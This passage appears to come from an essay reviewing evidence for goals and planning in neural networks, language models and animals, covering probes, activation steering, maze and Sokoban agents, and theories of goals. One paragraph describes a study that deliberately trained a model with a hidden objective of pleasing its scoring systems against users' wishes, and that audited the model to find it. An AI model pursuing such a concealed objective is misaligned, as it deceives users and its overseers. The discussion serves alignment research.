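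They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. The probes were linear, so they could only add up weighted activity and had little ability to work out a route themselves. With these probes, they could read routes from the network before the player had taken them. Many of these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they met, and the network could revise them when they turned out not to work.

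Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. When they added activity to the network that represented moves along the long route, the network often took that route. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues also controlled a Sokoban network's later moves by changing its internal activity. They noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more time to compute before pushing a box.

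Both teams trained their networks with a model-free method, yet the networks seem to predict the effects of their moves. The name of a training method is therefore poor evidence of what the trained network does.

The Sokoban network is almost the reverse of the fly, which can take on a new heading in minutes but steers towards it by fixed wiring. The network works out new routes for each level, but the experiments changed only those routes, not its preference for boxes on marked squares. That preference may be spread through its connections rather than held in a state that an experimenter could switch. The network's plans are good evidence that it chooses moves based on what they lead to, but weaker evidence that anything inside it represents the final outcome as a goal.

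### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, so people often assumed that it could not plan. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

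The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", although that doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the added word about 70% of the time.

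The model wrote different words leading up to different endings, as one would expect if its internal state stood for an outcome. If the feature for "green" had simply made related words more likely, that would explain why "green" appeared, but not why it came at the end of a line that made sense of it. Still, the outcome was only one line away, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are among the clearest.

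Larger models have been harder to study in this way, but in October 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic reported relevant experiments with models including Claude Opus 4.1. He made a model appear to have written an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he first added activity for "bread" to the model's earlier processing, it tended to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answers about what it had intended therefore seemed to draw on its earlier activity. This is only indirect evidence of a goal, because the intervention changed what the model said about an action and not which action it took.

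### Reading a maze from a language model

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside their maze-solving model, which coped with rotated mazes but was drawn to useless keys. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes (7 squares wide) and 78.7% of the time in the largest (15 squares wide). They wanted to know whether it failed because it had lost track of the maze.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason. They then used a probe to predict, from this activity and a square's coordinates, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A non-linear probe was right for at most 75.7% of squares, in mazes 11 wide, and a linear probe was right for 39.1%. They take this gap to suggest that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

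That doesn't follow, because a linear probe of this kind was very unlikely to succeed. It adds one score for the activity to another for the coordinates, so for any given activity it can only divide the grid into a few straight-edged regions, one for each kind of square. It couldn't reproduce a maze this way, however simply the model encoded one. The 75.7% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the outer ring of squares is always wall, a probe given only the size of the grid could get 40 of the 121 squares right.

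The evidence about the goal square is better. The non-linear probe correctly identified that square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, though it also labelled some neighbouring squares as the goal. Even in the largest mazes, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal. The coordinates alone can't explain this if the goal's position varied between mazes.

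The researchers trained other probes to predict the model's coming moves. The best one predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is too easy to beat, because routes through a maze contain straight stretches and a probe could do better just by repeating a likely direction. The researchers also checked whether the probe was solving the maze itself. If it were, a bigger probe should have done better, but after reasoning the four-layer probe did worse than the two-layer one. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after.

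They also compared the model's moves with the maps they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were best according to those maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the decoded one, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that many failures came from a blurred map rather than a weak goal. A person with a bad map can, after all, be trying hard to get somewhere. But a move that is wrong on one map will sometimes be right on another by chance, and the paper doesn't report how often. The real maze also predicted the moves better than the decoded maps did, since on average about 87% of the moves were best in the real maze.

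Interventions could have settled the matter. The researchers took pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They copied the model's activity on one maze into its run on the other, one layer at a time, and its move never changed in 456 runs. The move did change when they copied activity in every layer at once. In 144 control runs, where both mazes called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged, so the procedure wasn't disrupting the model.

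Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread across layers, which fits these results. But replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is much like showing it another maze, so changing every layer does little to identify a goal. Only decoding supports the claims that the model holds a rough map, plans several moves ahead and makes many of its mistakes because of the map. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that the causal links remain to be established.

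### Finding only what you look for

Experimenters choose the labels when they train a probe. Arghal and colleagues trained probes for walls and goals, so their probes could not show whether the model organises a maze by something else, such as dead ends. This is a greater worry when researchers study what a model wants than when they study how it represents a maze, since a researcher who suspects a model of wanting power will train a probe for power.

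An experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 partly answers this. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the systems that scored its answers would rate highly, including things that users wouldn't want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, so they could not have been looking for a goal they already had in mind. Three of them found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal activity or its training data. However, the successful teams also searched the training data, so their success can't be attributed entirely to looking inside the model, and the researchers had put the objective there themselves.

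Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a probe can also miss part of a goal, because that part may lie outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. The experimenter would find a state that stands for yellow things and could not read "cheese" from it. That seems right, but it is the same problem as with the door, the garden and the hedge, and transfer tests can help. If the mouse runs to a yellow block and ignores white cheese, its behaviour matches its inner state, and "cheese" was the wrong name for its goal.

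### What does "explicit" mean?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Many discussions of dangerous AI rely on a similar definition, but it is hard to say what is explicitly represented even in a person. Someone may step back whenever a stranger stands too close, in many different rooms, without anything in their brain that amounts to the sentence "keep a metre away". Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thinks it should get its queen out early. This description predicts how the program plays, though nothing like it is written in the code.

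It may be better to drop the word and ask questions that an experiment can answer. How simple a probe can read the state? How many other processes use it? Does a small change to it alter all the behaviour it is supposed to explain? The fly's goal heading is quite explicit by these standards, and the planned rhyme is somewhat less so. Researchers can read the goal square in the maze but have not yet managed to change it usefully.

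A system could also have a real goal that fails all of these tests, if the goal is spread so thinly through the network's connections that no single state represents it. The 456 runs without a change are therefore only weak evidence that the model lacked a goal. Someone who can't find a goal inside a system has to go back to testing it with devaluation and new situations, which work wherever the goal is.

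Rajcic and Søgaard go further and suggest that there may often be no goal to find. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, in which mice learned to visit four places in order. Many cells in the front of the brain tracked how far the mouse had got towards the next place, wherever that place was. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice represented their progress without needing to represent a particular goal. But El-Gaby and colleagues also found that some of these cells fired at a fixed point after a particular step, and that together they encoded the sequence of steps to come. A mouse with such cells has information about where it is going next, even if no single cell is devoted to the destination.

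### Goals that keep the organism going

Barandiaran and Rama doubt that goals are inner symbols. They think a goal is more like the shape of a surface on which a ball is rolling. The ball heads for a valley although nothing in the ball represents the valley. Living things reshape the surface as they move, so that reaching one goal flattens its valley while others deepen. A goal is the organism's own because of its place in a network of activities that keep one another going. A cat's trips to the garden, its hunting and its visits to the food bowl would all belong to such a network, and a trip fails if it doesn't help to sustain the other activities.

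They think a goal can't just be whatever state a system ends up in, because then a ball could never make a mistake and every living thing would have the goal of dying. They therefore also require the animal to start the action in relation to the goal, adjust it or try something else when it meets an obstacle, and finish in a way that makes sense, by recognising success, persisting or giving up. A cat that meows to be let out, tries the window when meowing fails, and settles down once it is outside would qualify.

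This account explains why success matters to the animal, which an inner state can't explain by itself. A laser can give a fly a new heading, but that heading serves the experimenter, not the fly. The account is also compatible with the evidence from the FC2 cells. Barandiaran and Rama say that goals need not be explicitly encoded, which allows that some are, and activity in a group of cells could be one of the things that shape the surface.

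The account is less useful as a test, however. All three requirements concern behaviour, and a long list of triggers could meet them in familiar surroundings. The account also makes whether a machine has goals depend on whether it maintains itself. The Sokoban network doesn't, so on this view it would have no goals of its own, however far ahead it planned. That may be acceptable to someone asking whether a machine can succeed or fail by its own standards, but someone trying to predict which way the network will push the next box can learn more from its internal activity.
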